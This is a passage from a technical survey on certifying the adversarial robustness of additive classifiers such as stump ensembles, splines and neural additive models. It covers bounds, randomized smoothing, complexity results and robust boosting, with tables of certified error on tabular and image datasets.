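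Wang and colleagues compared the approximation with mixed-integer linear programming, an exact method that can take exponential time, using ℓ1 budgets on five datasets. Robust test errors were identical on the breast-cancer and diabetes data and differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on the three image datasets. The approximation was 40 to 120 times faster, but the exact solver took only about a tenth of a second per image for these 20-stump models, so NP-completeness didn't prevent exact verification at that size.

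The faster method matters most in training, which needs a bound for every training example each time the ensemble grows. Wang and colleagues add one stump at a time, choosing its feature, threshold and two output values to minimise an exponential loss on the lower bound of the margin. For a fixed feature and threshold, this loss is convex in the two outputs, so a simple search finds the best pair. They also had to increase ε gradually, because starting with a large value made it harder for later stumps to improve the model.

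The table gives robust test error for ℓ1 attacks, with ordinary test error in brackets.

| Dataset and ℓ1 budget | Ordinary training | Trained for a box | Trained for ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 1.0 | 95.62% (0.73%) | 99.27% (4.37%) | 35.77% (1.46%) |
| Images of shoes, 0.5 | 87.5% (5.05%) | 57.05% (9.25%) | 32.20% (12.40%) |
| Digits 1 and 5, 1.0 | 66.01% (0.59%) | 17.46% (1.33%) | 16.23% (4.49%) |
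| Digits 2 and 6, 1.0 | 99.49% (2.81%) | 44.22% (3.91%) | 33.46% (7.73%) |

On the breast-cancer data, training for a box of 0.3 did not help against an ℓ1 budget of 1.0. The features range from 0 to 1, so this budget lets an attacker move any one feature across its whole range, which the box does not allow. With smaller budgets, the two kinds of training gave similar results because an ℓ1 ball lies inside the box with the same ε. On the three image datasets, ℓ1 training also raised ordinary error. For the digits 1 and 5, it more than tripled that error while improving robustness by about one percentage point.

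### A Lagrangian bound for the ℓ2 ball

A different relaxation restores the one-feature-at-a-time calculation for any kind of component. Replace the limit on total distance with a charge of λ per unit of squared distance, where λ is zero or more. Every change in the ball satisfies δ1² + … + δd² ≤ ε², so adding λ·(δ1² + … + δd² − ε²) to the score cannot raise it. The verifier can then drop the shared limit, which can only lower the minimum further. For true class +1 this gives

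min F(x + δ) ≥ c − λε² + Σ min [gi(xi + δi) + λδi²],

where each minimum on the right runs over a single interval, from −ε to ε. The new term is a parabola, so the methods for splines, staircases and ReLU components still apply with small changes. For a staircase, the verifier only has to compare the nearest point of each step.

Every λ gives a sound bound, and λ = 0 gives the bound for the box that encloses the ball. The bound is a concave function of λ, so a one-dimensional search finds the best value. In both models above, the best λ is 3.2. At that value, the attacker gains 0.4 − 3.2 × 0.09 = 0.112 by reaching the first step and nothing from the other two, and the λε² term adds 0.8.

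| Worst-case drop, ε = 0.5 | Exact | Lagrangian bound | Enclosing box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.912 | 1.7 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.912 | 1.5 |

The Lagrangian bound is much tighter than the box bound, but it cannot certify model B at a margin of 0.85, even though that decision is robust. The relaxation in effect lets the attacker get 64% of the third step's drop by using 64% of the budget the full step requires. For staircases, at most one feature is split this way at the best λ, so the error is at most that feature's worst-case drop. The bound is therefore close to exact when many features each contribute a little, and weakest when a few large steps decide the outcome. If every component of the margin is convex, as in a linear model, the bound is exact.

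### Smoothing without sampling

Randomized smoothing gives an ℓ2 certificate for a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, but it normally has to estimate the vote share by sampling. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, calculate the share exactly. Their method combines the stumps for each feature into one step function. The noise distribution gives the probability that the noisy feature falls on each step. Because the noise is independent across features and each step function reads only one feature, the functions' outputs are also independent, so the method can compute the distribution of their sum by adding one feature at a time.

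Suppose one staircase outputs 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and another outputs 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The sum is 0 with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and 1 with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23. Sums of 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.48 and 0.27. If the model outputs the positive class whenever the sum is at least 1, that class's vote share is exactly 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.98) = 0.51.

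If the stumps' outputs could take any value, the number of possible sums could grow exponentially with the number of features. Horváth and colleagues prevent this by rounding each stump's outputs to a grid, typically of 100 values, before defining the smoothed model. The calculation is then exact for the rounded model. With uniform noise between −s and s, the same calculation gives an ℓ1 radius of 2s(p − ½), where p is the vote share.

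Computing the shares exactly also allows larger certified radii. With 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, sampling cannot establish a share above about 0.99993, even if every sample votes for the same class. This limits the radius to 3.8 standard deviations of the noise. On the digits 1 and 5, the exact method raised the average certified radius by 33.1% compared with 100,000 samples, and it took less than a millisecond per image.

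The stumps must still perform well under noise. On the breast-cancer data with a noise level of 1, stumps trained on clean inputs gave a smoothed accuracy of only 26.3%. Horváth and colleagues instead choose each threshold and output from the probabilities that noisy training examples fall on either side, which raised the accuracy to 100%. They also propose two boosting methods:

- RobTreeBoost looks at the percentile of the output distribution that determines whether an example is certified at the target radius. Each new stump is fitted to the difference between that value and the true label.
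- RobAdaBoost trains a series of stump ensembles, giving more weight to examples that the latest ensemble fails to certify. The ensembles then take a weighted vote, and the combined radius is the largest one that ensembles holding more than half the weight can each certify.

The next table compares the certified accuracy of the boosted, smoothed models with the results of Wang and colleagues. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii are in brackets.

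| Dataset | ℓ1, Wang and colleagues | ℓ1, smoothed | ℓ2, Wang and colleagues | ℓ2, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (1.0; 0.7) | 64.2% | 83.9% | 60.6% | 82.5% |
| Images of shoes (0.5; 0.4) | 67.8% | 84.2% | 51.5% | 84.5% |
| Digits 1 and 5 (1.0; 0.8) | 83.8% | 98.1% | 63.4% | 96.3% |
| Digits 2 and 6 (1.0; 0.8) | 66.5% | 94.1% | 23.0% | 89.6% |

These are large gains, but Horváth and colleagues certify only the smoothed classifier, whereas Wang and colleagues certify the stump ensemble itself. The smoothed classifier can differ substantially from the original ensemble. At high noise levels, Horváth and colleagues' training method chose some thresholds outside the range of the data. Such a threshold has no effect on any real image until noise is added, so the original component's shape plot is flat where the smoothed model responds to the feature. Averaging the noisy scores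 instead of counting votes would keep the model additive, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The formula for vote shares would then no longer apply, so the certificate would have to come from the slopes of the averaged components.

Horváth and colleagues also certify joint changes to numerical and categorical features. They add noise only to the numerical features and apply the ℓ0 method to the categorical ones. For each categorical feature, they compute the most that changing its value could move the score towards the wrong class. They then add up the largest of these shifts and move the whole output distribution by that total before calculating the vote share.

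One test of joint certificates used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Balanced certified accuracy, the average over the two classes, was 73.9% for an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 with no categorical changes. It fell to 61.7% with one categorical change, 46.2% with two and 31.4% with three. At a radius of 1.0, a model with numerical and categorical features reached 48.7%, compared with 14.5% for a model with only numerical features. Part of that advantage comes from the threat model, which allowed no categorical changes in this comparison. With one allowed, the first model's accuracy fell to 34.3%.

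### Which components and inputs make a difference?

Even without a shared budget, the verifier must find the minimum of each component. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan and colleagues examine how the difficulty of several questions depends on the type of component and the values the features can take. One is whether fixing a given set of features guarantees the decision. If the set is empty and the inputs are limited to a box, this is the ordinary robustness question.

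The table shows the main results. The class coNP contains problems whose "no" answers are easy to check, and #P contains problems of counting solutions. Complete problems in either class almost certainly have no polynomial-time algorithm.

| Question | Any component, a few values per feature | Splines, continuous features | NAMs, continuous features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does fixing these features guarantee the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
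| Can changing at most k features flip it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this feature irrelevant to every decision? | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What share of inputs gives the same decision? | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

If a feature has only a few possible values, the verifier can try them all, so the type of component does not matter for the first two questions. Checking whether a feature is irrelevant is harder in that setting, because a small change in its component can change the decision only if the other components can bring the score close enough to the threshold. Finding out whether they can is another Knapsack-like problem. With continuous splines, the sum of the other components takes every value between its extremes, so any component that isn't flat can change some decision unless the model always gives the same output.

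The hardness result for NAMs depends on deep components. A whole number x between 0 and 2^n − 1 can encode n true-or-false values in its binary digits, and a deep network with one input can extract them. The leading digit equals min(1, max(0, x − 2^(n−1) + 1)). The network subtracts that digit's contribution to x, repeats the step for the next digit, and then feeds the digits into a logic problem. A single component can therefore contain an NP-hard problem, but it needs more layers as n grows, which is consistent with the polynomial bound for components with a fixed number of layers.

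EBMs cannot have the same complexity as NAMs on the first two questions unless P = NP, although Bassan and colleagues say they do. Their appendix defines an EBM component as a weighted sum of trees that all compare the same feature with fixed thresholds. If the trees contain T thresholds in total, the component has at most T + 1 constant pieces, so a program can find its minimum and maximum in polynomial time by evaluating every piece. The appendix also proves that both questions are easy for any additive model whose components allow this.

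The error is in the hardness proof, which also encodes true-or-false values as the binary digits of x. It uses the test x ≥ 2^j to check whether digit j is 1, but x can be at least 2^j even when digit j is 0. For example, with digits numbered from zero, the formula "X0 or not X1" is false at x = 2 (10 in binary), because X0 is false and X1 is true. The proof replaces this formula with two trees, one testing x ≥ 1 and the other x < 2. Every x passes at least one of these tests, so the EBM always outputs 1, which the proof would wrongly treat as showing that the formula is always true.

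Adding more thresholds does not fix the argument, because the last binary digit changes at every whole number. A tree ensemble would need 2^n − 1 thresholds to compute that digit, which would make the model exponentially large. For these two questions, EBMs without pairwise terms should be grouped with splines.

The problem in the last row of the table stays hard even for linear models, but Bassan and colleagues show that it becomes manageable when each feature has only a few values and the model's numbers have low precision. Dynamic programming can then count how many inputs produce each possible score. Horváth and colleagues use the same effect when they round the outputs of their stumps, which reduces an intractable counting problem to a short table.

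### Constraints between features

Constraints between real features make some points in a box impossible. For example, several shares must total 100%, and an applicant's oldest account cannot be older than the applicant. A box certificate is still sound, but as with the impossible inputs in the census data, the verifier may fail to certify a prediction that only impossible points would change, so it is no longer complete.

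One-hot codes are a common example. They represent a category by several columns, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. Suppose an applicant's current category contributes +0.3 to the score and each of three alternatives would contribute −0.4. A verifier that treats the columns as independent switches off the first and switches on all the others, which lowers the score by 1.5. The largest real drop is 0.7, because only one alternative can be on at a time. Treating the four columns as one categorical feature makes the calculation exact again. It also makes ℓ0 limits meaningful, since a single change of category alters two columns but only one feature.

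A constraint that fixes the features' total is harder to remove. Suppose two linear components both have a slope of 4, and each feature can move by up to 0.1. The box alone allows both features to fall, which lowers the score by 0.8. If their total is fixed, one must rise by as much as the other falls, so the score does not change. Adding a Lagrangian term, μ·(δ1 + … + δd), to the score helps here too. The term is zero for any change that preserves the total, so the verifier can use any μ, positive or negative, and minimise each component separately. In this example, μ = −4 cancels both slopes and gives the exact answer.

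With staircase components, requiring the feature values to keep a fixed total can make exact certification NP-hard, even inside a box. Suppose one feature has a flat component and can fall by at most C, while all the others can only rise. Because the total is fixed, the rises can add up to at most C, which recreates the Knapsack budget. Certification is easier when the constraints form a chain, linking each feature to the next. For staircases, a dynamic program can move along the chain and record the lowest score so far for each possible position of the current feature.

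A box can also leave out real changes when one feature is calculated from another. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and debt payments of $12,000 has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.30. If the income falls to $30,000, the ratio rises to 0.40. A box that allows this fall in income but lets the ratio move by only 0.05 excludes this case, so its certificate doesn't cover it. The verifier has to either widen the limit on the ratio or treat income and debt as the inputs. With income and debt as the inputs, the ratio is an interaction between them, so the model is no longer additive in those inputs.

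## Is a model that is easy to certify also robust?

A linear classifier is the easiest additive model to certify, but it can be among the most fragile. If each feature can change by up to ε, the components' worst-case drops in the margin add up to ε·(|w1| + … + |wd|), where wi is the slope of component i. This total is the same at every input, so the verifier computes it once and certifies every decision whose margin exceeds it.

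That total grows with the number of features. If 784 pixels each have a weight of magnitude 0.05, an attacker limited to a box of ε = 0.25 can move the score by up to 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. Randomly moving every pixel up or down by 0.25 typically changes the score by only about 0.35, because most of the changes cancel out. A linear model can therefore look stable under random noise and still be vulnerable to an attacker.

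A model that is easy to certify may not be robust. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested a logistic regression, which applies a threshold to a linear score. The model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that most increased the model's loss, the error rate rose to 99%. Because the score is linear, no other change of up to 0.25 per pixel does more damage, so 99% is the exact robust test error for changes of that size. People can still read the altered digits, since almost every pixel in the originals is close to black or white.

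Deep networks did little better. The same kind of attack raised the error rate of a maxout network, a deep network built from piecewise-linear units, to 89.4%, and stronger attacks might have raised it further. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can represent a function that separates the classes and stays constant around each training example. Training on attacked examples reduced the network's error under this attack to 17.9%.

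### Steps can protect weak features

An additive model with curved or step-shaped components can also stay constant around training examples if the feature values are far enough apart. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an artificial task that shows how much this can matter. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of n features independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, and the attacker can move every feature by up to ε = 0.5.

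Each feature alone barely predicts the label, but the sign of the sum of many features predicts it accurately. With n = 10,000, the sum multiplied by y averages 200 and has a standard deviation of about 100, so its sign is wrong only 2.3% of the time. The attacker can move the sum by 5,000. Rounding each feature to −1 or +1 before adding removes the attack's effect, because a feature that starts at 1 never falls below 0.5.

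| Classifier, n = 10,000 | Error on clean inputs | Error with random noise up to 0.5 | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of one feature | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| Sign of the sum | 2.3% | 2.7% | Almost 100% |
| Sign of the sum of rounded features | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Nakkiran proves that for attacks of this size every linear classifier has a robust error above some fixed positive level, however large n is. Among linear classifiers that add up a chosen subset of the features, robust error approaches 100% as ordinary error approaches zero. (The proof puts the average of y times a feature at 0.01, but 0.51 − 0.49 is 0.02, so the theorem needs ε to be above 0.02.)

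Having more features lets a model become accurate by pooling features that are each too weak to withstand ε. The extra features do not cause the fragility by themselves, because the average margin grows at the same rate as the attack. Twenty of these weak features would give an accuracy of only about 54%, so an accurate model with 20 inputs must rely on stronger ones. The construction is therefore a better warning about images than about a credit model with a few dozen inputs.

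The rounded classifier is additive, although Nakkiran presents it as the more complex of the two. Each component is a single step at zero, so the model is a stump ensemble with one stump per feature. A verifier can certify both this model and the linear sum exactly, yet their robust errors are nearly opposite. To be robust, the rounded classifier needs only components that are flat where the data lie, not interactions between features.

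### When flat components are not enough

The features in Nakkiran's task take two well-separated values, which leaves a wide gap between them for the step. Suppose instead that a feature's values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its component has to rise by 1 over that range, and ε = 0.1. With a straight line, nearly every input has a worst-case drop of 0.1. With a step at 0.5, inputs between 0.5 and 0.6 have a drop of 1 and all the others have none. The average drop is about 0.1 either way. If the model adds up many such independent features, the total drop is also about the same for steps as for lines.

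Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) encountered this limit with real images in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*. They replaced each pixel with the nearest value from a short list before passing the image to a neural network. On handwritten digits, a list of two values improved robustness substantially, and they could certify the result. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the method failed even when they chose the list to fit the data. Pixel values in photographs don't form separate clusters, so a short list discards detail that the classifier needs, while a long one has values so close together that a small change moves a pixel from one to the next. Their networks use interactions, but the problem arises within single pixels, so it applies equally to the steps of an additive model.

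Even where gaps exist, training has to place the steps in them, and ordinary boosting is not designed to do that. Wang and colleagues' ordinarily trained stumps were accurate on clean breast-cancer data but failed almost completely under an ℓ1 attack.

On some tasks, a model needs interactions between features to be robust, but not to be accurate. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example with tiny images that each contain a vertical or a horizontal line. The line's pixels are 1 and the background is 0, but every pixel in a vertical image is brighter by a small amount a, and every pixel in a horizontal image is darker by a. Adding up the pixels classifies every image correctly, because vertical images have the larger total. To fool this classifier, an attacker only has to remove the small difference in brightness.

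No choice of components can fix this. A 2 × 2 image can have the line in either column or either row, so there are four possible images. By moving every pixel by *a*, the attacker can make all pixels exactly 0 or 1. Each pixel is then 1 in one vertical image and 0 in the other, and the same is true of the two horizontal images. In any additive model, the scores of the two vertical images therefore have the same sum as the scores of the two horizontal ones, so the model cannot score both vertical images above zero and both horizontal ones below. At least one of the four images is thus vulnerable to a change of *a* per pixel.

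Fawzi and colleagues give a classifier with interactions that avoids the problem. For a 2 × 2 image with x1 and x2 in the left column and x3 and x4 in the right, its score is (x1 − x4)·(x2 − x3). This equals 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones, whatever the value of a. To change the sign, an attacker has to move two pixels by 0.5 each, a straight-line distance of 0.71. For the best linear classifier, the distance is 0.1 when a = 0.05.

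They conclude that classifiers are fragile when they are too inflexible for the task. For linear classifiers, they prove that if the classes are equally common and the model has no intercept and makes no errors, the average distance to the decision boundary is at most half the distance between the class means. In the line example, the means are close together because the two kinds of line average out to the same grey.

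Their experiment on handwritten 4s and 5s supports the same conclusion. A linear classifier had a test error of 7.0%, and an ℓ2 change averaging 0.08 was enough to flip its decisions. The most flexible classifier, which used a narrow Gaussian kernel to compare whole images, had a test error of 0.5% and needed an average change of at most 0.32. This figure is an upper bound because their search may have missed smaller changes. For comparison, the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72 away on average. The kernel adds both curvature within pixels and interactions between them, so the experiment cannot show which helped.

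### Tasks with no simple robust classifier

In Nakkiran's second construction, no fast classifier is robust. The label is a function g of n bits, so irregular that no algorithm running in less than exponential time predicts it noticeably better than guessing. Most random functions have this property. The input consists of the n bits and one extra feature equal to ε·g. A single stump on the extra feature is perfectly accurate, but an attacker can erase that feature with a change of size ε, and the classifier then has to compute g from the bits. A robust classifier exists, because the bits still determine the label, but any fast classifier has a robust error close to 50%.

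The stump is sparse, readable and trivial to certify, but the verifier would correctly report that none of its decisions is robust. Replacing it with a larger additive model or a deep network of practical size would not help.

The two constructions prove that a model can be accurate and stable under random noise without being robust, and that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can come from the chosen class of models rather than the task. They don't show how often real data behave this way, and Nakkiran calls the second distribution "unlikely to appear in Nature". His argument that robust image classifiers exist rests on human vision. There is no equivalent argument for credit or laboratory data, where two people with nearly identical records can have different outcomes.

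A related difficulty is that sometimes a fast robust classifier exists but no fast algorithm can find it from data. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, prove that any task of this kind would yield a one-way function, the basic ingredient of cryptography. They offer this as a reason for optimism, because they would be surprised if natural images contained such a function. However, their definition of "hard to learn" is demanding, since it requires a single attack procedure to defeat every learning algorithm. Their argument also doesn't cover Nakkiran's second construction, in which no fast robust classifier exists.

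### Does robustness take more parameters?

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) connects a model's robustness to its size. If a model with p parameters fits n training examples with d features more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L must be at least of order √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors. Fitting the examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly, with L of order one, takes about n·d.

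The proof first considers one fixed function. In many high-dimensional distributions, a function that changes slowly is almost constant across most inputs, so its chance of matching n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with published experiments on handwritten digits, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The estimate from the law is between 1 and 10 million parameters, depending on how many dimensions the digits effectively have.

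An additive model with B adjustable values per component has p = d·B, so the law gives L of at least order √(n/B). Additive models also face a stricter limit that increasing B does not relax. Suppose the labels are coin flips and each feature varies over a range of 1/√d, so that the inputs fill a cube of diameter 1. If the examples are sorted by one feature, the positive and negative labels above any cut-off nearly cancel, leaving a total of order √n. A component with Lipschitz constant Lj can therefore add at most about Lj·√n/√d to the sum of label times score over the training set. All the components together add at most about L·√n, where L is the square root of the sum of the Lj². A perfect fit requires that sum to equal n, so L must be at least of order √n.

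With 10,000 examples, that means a constant of order 100, while Bubeck and Sellke describe a non-additive function that fits the same kind of data with a constant of order one. An additive model that memorises random labels must therefore be steep. Leaving the noise unfitted avoids this problem, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level avoids their law too. Similarly, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) prove in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that if inputs form tight clusters and some training labels are wrong, any classifier that fits every label is vulnerable across those clusters. In their experiments, networks trained for robustness left some mislabelled images unfitted.

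Later work extends the law to more models and data. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves a version for piecewise-linear networks with weights of any size, a class that contains every additive model with continuous piecewise-linear components. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends it to data with heavier tails and cites a type of model that stays fragile however many parameters it has. Having enough parameters is thus necessary for a smooth fit below the noise level but may not be sufficient. The law also concerns training data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model which fits below the noise level and is smooth enough must have a larger worst-case loss on new data than on its training data, so its robustness on the training set overstates its robustness on new data.

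Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, found that deep networks with fewer output classes are harder to attack. This result seems to point in the opposite direction because the paper calls such networks "simpler". They trained networks to recognise one class of photograph, with the remaining images labelled in more or less detail, and counted an attack as successful only if it moved an image into or out of that class. Networks trained with two labels withstood more attacks than networks trained with ten.

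They then combined ten two-class networks into one ten-class classifier. This raised accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 from 47.4% to 55.4% for a small network and from 61.5% to 63.5% for a larger one. The combined classifier contains ten networks instead of one, so the gain is hardly evidence that robustness needs less capacity. Sanyal and colleagues found that labels dividing a class into natural subclasses improved robustness, so the effect seems to depend on how the classes are divided. Neither finding is evidence for or against making a model additive.

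### What does an exact certificate leave open?

Even when a model is robust and its certificate is exact, the guarantee is narrow. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates for AI models may provide "security theater" because users think the certificates guarantee more than they do. Most of the methods they discuss are for deep networks, and several of their objections are weaker when the model is additive and the threat model is a box.

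Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle, and the certificate doesn't depend on random sampling. Cullen and colleagues also complain that certified distances are often too small to rule out imperceptible changes. An exact method finds the true distance to the nearest change of class, so a small distance reflects a weakness in the model, not the verifier. Software errors and rounding remain possible, but a program that adds up one minimum per feature is fairly easy to audit. Cullen and colleagues even suggest that the only dependable information is the absence of a certificate. For an additive model whose input changes are limited to a box, that absence is conclusive, since the verifier can supply an input that changes the decision.

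Their main objection still fully holds: a certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. A model that approves every loan has a certificate for every applicant. Measuring certified accuracy on a labelled test set reveals this problem, but once the model is in use, nobody knows the right answer for a new applicant in advance.

Another objection is that an attacker may have altered the input before the verifier received it, since adversarial examples can have certificates too. Whether this matters depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker can move each feature by at most 0.1 and the received input has a certificate for ε = 0.1, the original input lies inside the certified box, so the model would have given it the same class. A certificate for ε = 0.05 wouldn't justify that conclusion. The direction of the changes also matters. If a malware writer can only add features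 to a file, the verifier has to check what happens when features are removed from the file it received.

An exact certificate also gives no protection outside its threat model. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white, so a box certificate with ε = 0.3 does not cover the shift. Certificates of this kind do not address tampering with the training data or theft of the model either.

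Cullen and colleagues warn that attackers can use certificates to learn how far they need to move an input, and they recommend limiting access to trusted users. This precaution does little for an additive model with published shape plots, because anyone with the plots can calculate the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction.

They acknowledge the objection that partial protection is better than none, but reply that users who see the word "guarantee" may neglect other safeguards. This is a prediction about how people behave, and they call for research on how the way certificates are presented affects what users expect. Meanwhile, a developer can make misunderstanding less likely by stating the threat model, the value of ε and the certified accuracy wherever the guarantee appears.

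## How do robustly trained additive models compare with trees and deep networks?

Ordinary boosting accepts any threshold that separates the training examples, even one right next to them. Andriushchenko and Hein chose each new stump by how well the model did under the worst allowed attack on each training example, which they could calculate exactly because the model is additive. They also trained deeper trees in almost the same way, so the difference in certified error between the two roughly measures how much additivity increases it.

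### Training on the exact worst case

The method uses the exponential loss, exp(−y·F(x)), which falls as the margin y·F(x) rises and grows quickly once the margin turns negative. The most damaging change to an input is therefore the one that minimises the margin, so the robust loss of an example is exp(−G(x, y)), where G(x, y) is the minimum margin in the box.

A new stump on feature j adds wl to the score everywhere, and a further wr wherever xj ≥ b. It does not affect the worst case for any other feature, so the algorithm can add those up beforehand. Call their total A. The new minimum margin is

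A + y·wl + min(hl, hr + y·wr),

where hl and hr are the lowest contributions to the margin that the existing component reaches to the left and to the right of b, within the box. If the whole interval lies on one side of b, only that side's term remains.

For a positive example with hl = −0.1 and hr = 0.2, setting wr = −0.5 lowers the right side to −0.3, and the attacker moves there. Setting wr = +0.5 raises the right side to 0.7, but the attacker moves to the left side, where the contribution is still −0.1. Raising wr above −0.3 therefore doesn't improve the worst case for this example.

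For a fixed feature and threshold, the margin on any one changed input is a linear function of the stump's two output values, wl and wr. The minimum margin is the smallest of several linear functions, so it is concave. A decreasing convex loss applied to a concave function is convex, and so is the sum of the losses over all examples. The search for wl and wr therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The algorithm alternates between using a formula to find the best wl for the current wr and using bisection to find the best wr for the current wl. If every example on one side of the threshold has the same label, the best output there is infinite, so Andriushchenko and Hein limit outputs to between −1 and 1.

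To choose b, the algorithm tries a threshold just outside each end of every training example's interval, which gives at most 2n candidates for n examples. Suppose ε = 0.1, with a negative example at 0.3 and a positive one at 0.6. Any threshold between them classifies both correctly, but only those between 0.4 and 0.5 still do so when an attacker can move each example by up to 0.1. The candidates just above 0.4 and just below 0.5 tie, and the algorithm uses their midpoint, 0.45.

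Each candidate requires computing the worst case for all n examples, so with T stumps the search takes O(n² T log T) time per feature. The algorithm repeats this search for every feature each time it adds a stump. Convexity also holds for only one stump at a time, and boosting never revises earlier stumps, so the final ensemble may not be the best additive model for the data.

A faster version of the training method replaces the exact minimum with the sum of each stump's own minimum. In the earlier staircase example, with steps of −0.3, +0.5, −0.4 and +0.2, the lowest level is 0.3 below the start. The faster bound counts both downward steps and neither upward one, which gives 0.7 below the start. This bound is sound but loose, because it in effect lets the attacker give one feature two values at once. Training with it was about four times faster and produced similar robust errors. On seven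 of eight datasets, the bound gave the same robust error for the finished model as the exact calculation.

### A tree-by-tree bound

For trees with more than one split, exact certification is NP-hard, so Andriushchenko and Hein use the same kind of bound. They find the worst leaf the attacker can reach in each tree and add up these worst cases. The search takes time proportional to the number of leaves. The sum is sound but can be too low, since there may be no single input that reaches all those leaves.

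The training algorithm grows each new tree by splitting one leaf at a time. Choosing the two output values is again a convex problem, over the examples whose boxes overlap that leaf. An example close to a threshold can reach both sides and so counts in several branches. A split can therefore help its own branch but worsen the bound for the whole tree, so the algorithm prunes the finished tree from the leaves upward, keeping only splits that lower the overall bound. In the extreme case, pruning leaves only a stump, which is sure to lower the bound. Training time grows with n², compared with n log n for XGBoost, a standard boosting library.

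The bound is loose for ordinary trees but tight for trees trained with it. When telling handwritten 2s from 6s, it certified none of the ordinary model's decisions, although an exact solver found about 10% of them robust. For the robustly trained trees, robust error was 4.1% by the bound and 3.8% by the exact solver. The gap was larger on all ten digits, where the bound gave 15.8% and the solver 12.5%, but the bound took 4.6 seconds for the whole test set and the solver took five and a half days. For a restricted class of boosted trees, *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) shows that exact verification takes polynomial time.

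### Results on eight two-class tasks

The experiments cover three tabular datasets with 8 to 10 features and five pairs of image classes. All features lie between 0 and 1. The trees have a depth of four, so each path from root to leaf has splits on up to four features. Andriushchenko and Hein set aside a fifth of the training data to choose the number of boosting rounds. The table gives exact robust test error in percent, with ordinary test error in brackets.

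| Task and ε | Ordinary stumps | Robust stumps, exact loss | Robust stumps, bounded loss | Robust trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 98.5 (2.9) | 10.9 (5.1) | 10.9 (4.4) | 6.6 (0.7) |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 54.5 (24.7) | 31.8 (27.3) | 33.1 (28.6) | 35.7 (27.3) |
| Non-coding RNA, 0.025 | 42.8 (4.7) | 22.6 (11.2) | 22.4 (11.2) | 21.3 (6.9) |
| Digits 1 and 5, 0.3 | 85.4 (0.5) | 3.6 (0.7) | 3.3 (0.6) | 1.3 (0.2) |
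| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 99.9 (1.7) | 9.2 (3.0) | 9.1 (3.0) | 3.8 (0.7) |
| Sandals and sneakers, 0.1 | 100 (2.4) | 10.8 (5.7) | 11.8 (6.2) | 8.0 (3.6) |
| Signs: 100 limit and roadworks, 8/255 | 9.9 (1.1) | 6.7 (2.0) | 8.9 (2.8) | 4.7 (2.6) |
| Signs: 30 and 70 limits, 8/255 | 53.7 (11.3) | 27.6 (12.9) | 26.9 (12.7) | 20.9 (13.8) |

The largest differences in the table are between ordinary and robust stumps, which are the same type of model. On the breast-cancer data, robust training reduced robust error from 98.5% to 10.9%, while ordinary error rose by about two percentage points. Certificates were equally easy to compute for the ordinary and robust stumps.

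Training on attacked examples, the usual approach for neural networks, worked less well. Stumps trained that way had a robust error of 15.3% on the breast-cancer data and 22.5% on the digits 2 and 6. An attack that fails to find the worst change underestimates the loss, and Andriushchenko and Hein see no reason to train on an underestimate when a tight bound is available. Their method also gave a lower robust error than an earlier approximate method by Hongge Chen and colleagues on seven of the eight tasks with stumps, and on all eight with trees.

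The learned thresholds help explain the improvement. More than 80% of the pixels in the digit images are exactly 0 or 1. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so neither can cross a threshold between those values. Andriushchenko and Hein plotted the thresholds of their trees for the digits 2 and 6. Nearly all of the robust model's thresholds fell between 0.3 and 0.7, while most of the ordinary model's were close to 0 or 1. The plot is for trees, but robust training should favor the same range in stumps, since black and white pixels give the stump algorithm candidate thresholds just above 0.3 and just below 0.7. Thresholds learned in this range in effect round the pixels, which is also what makes the additive classifier in Nakkiran's artificial task robust.

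### What the gap between stumps and trees measures

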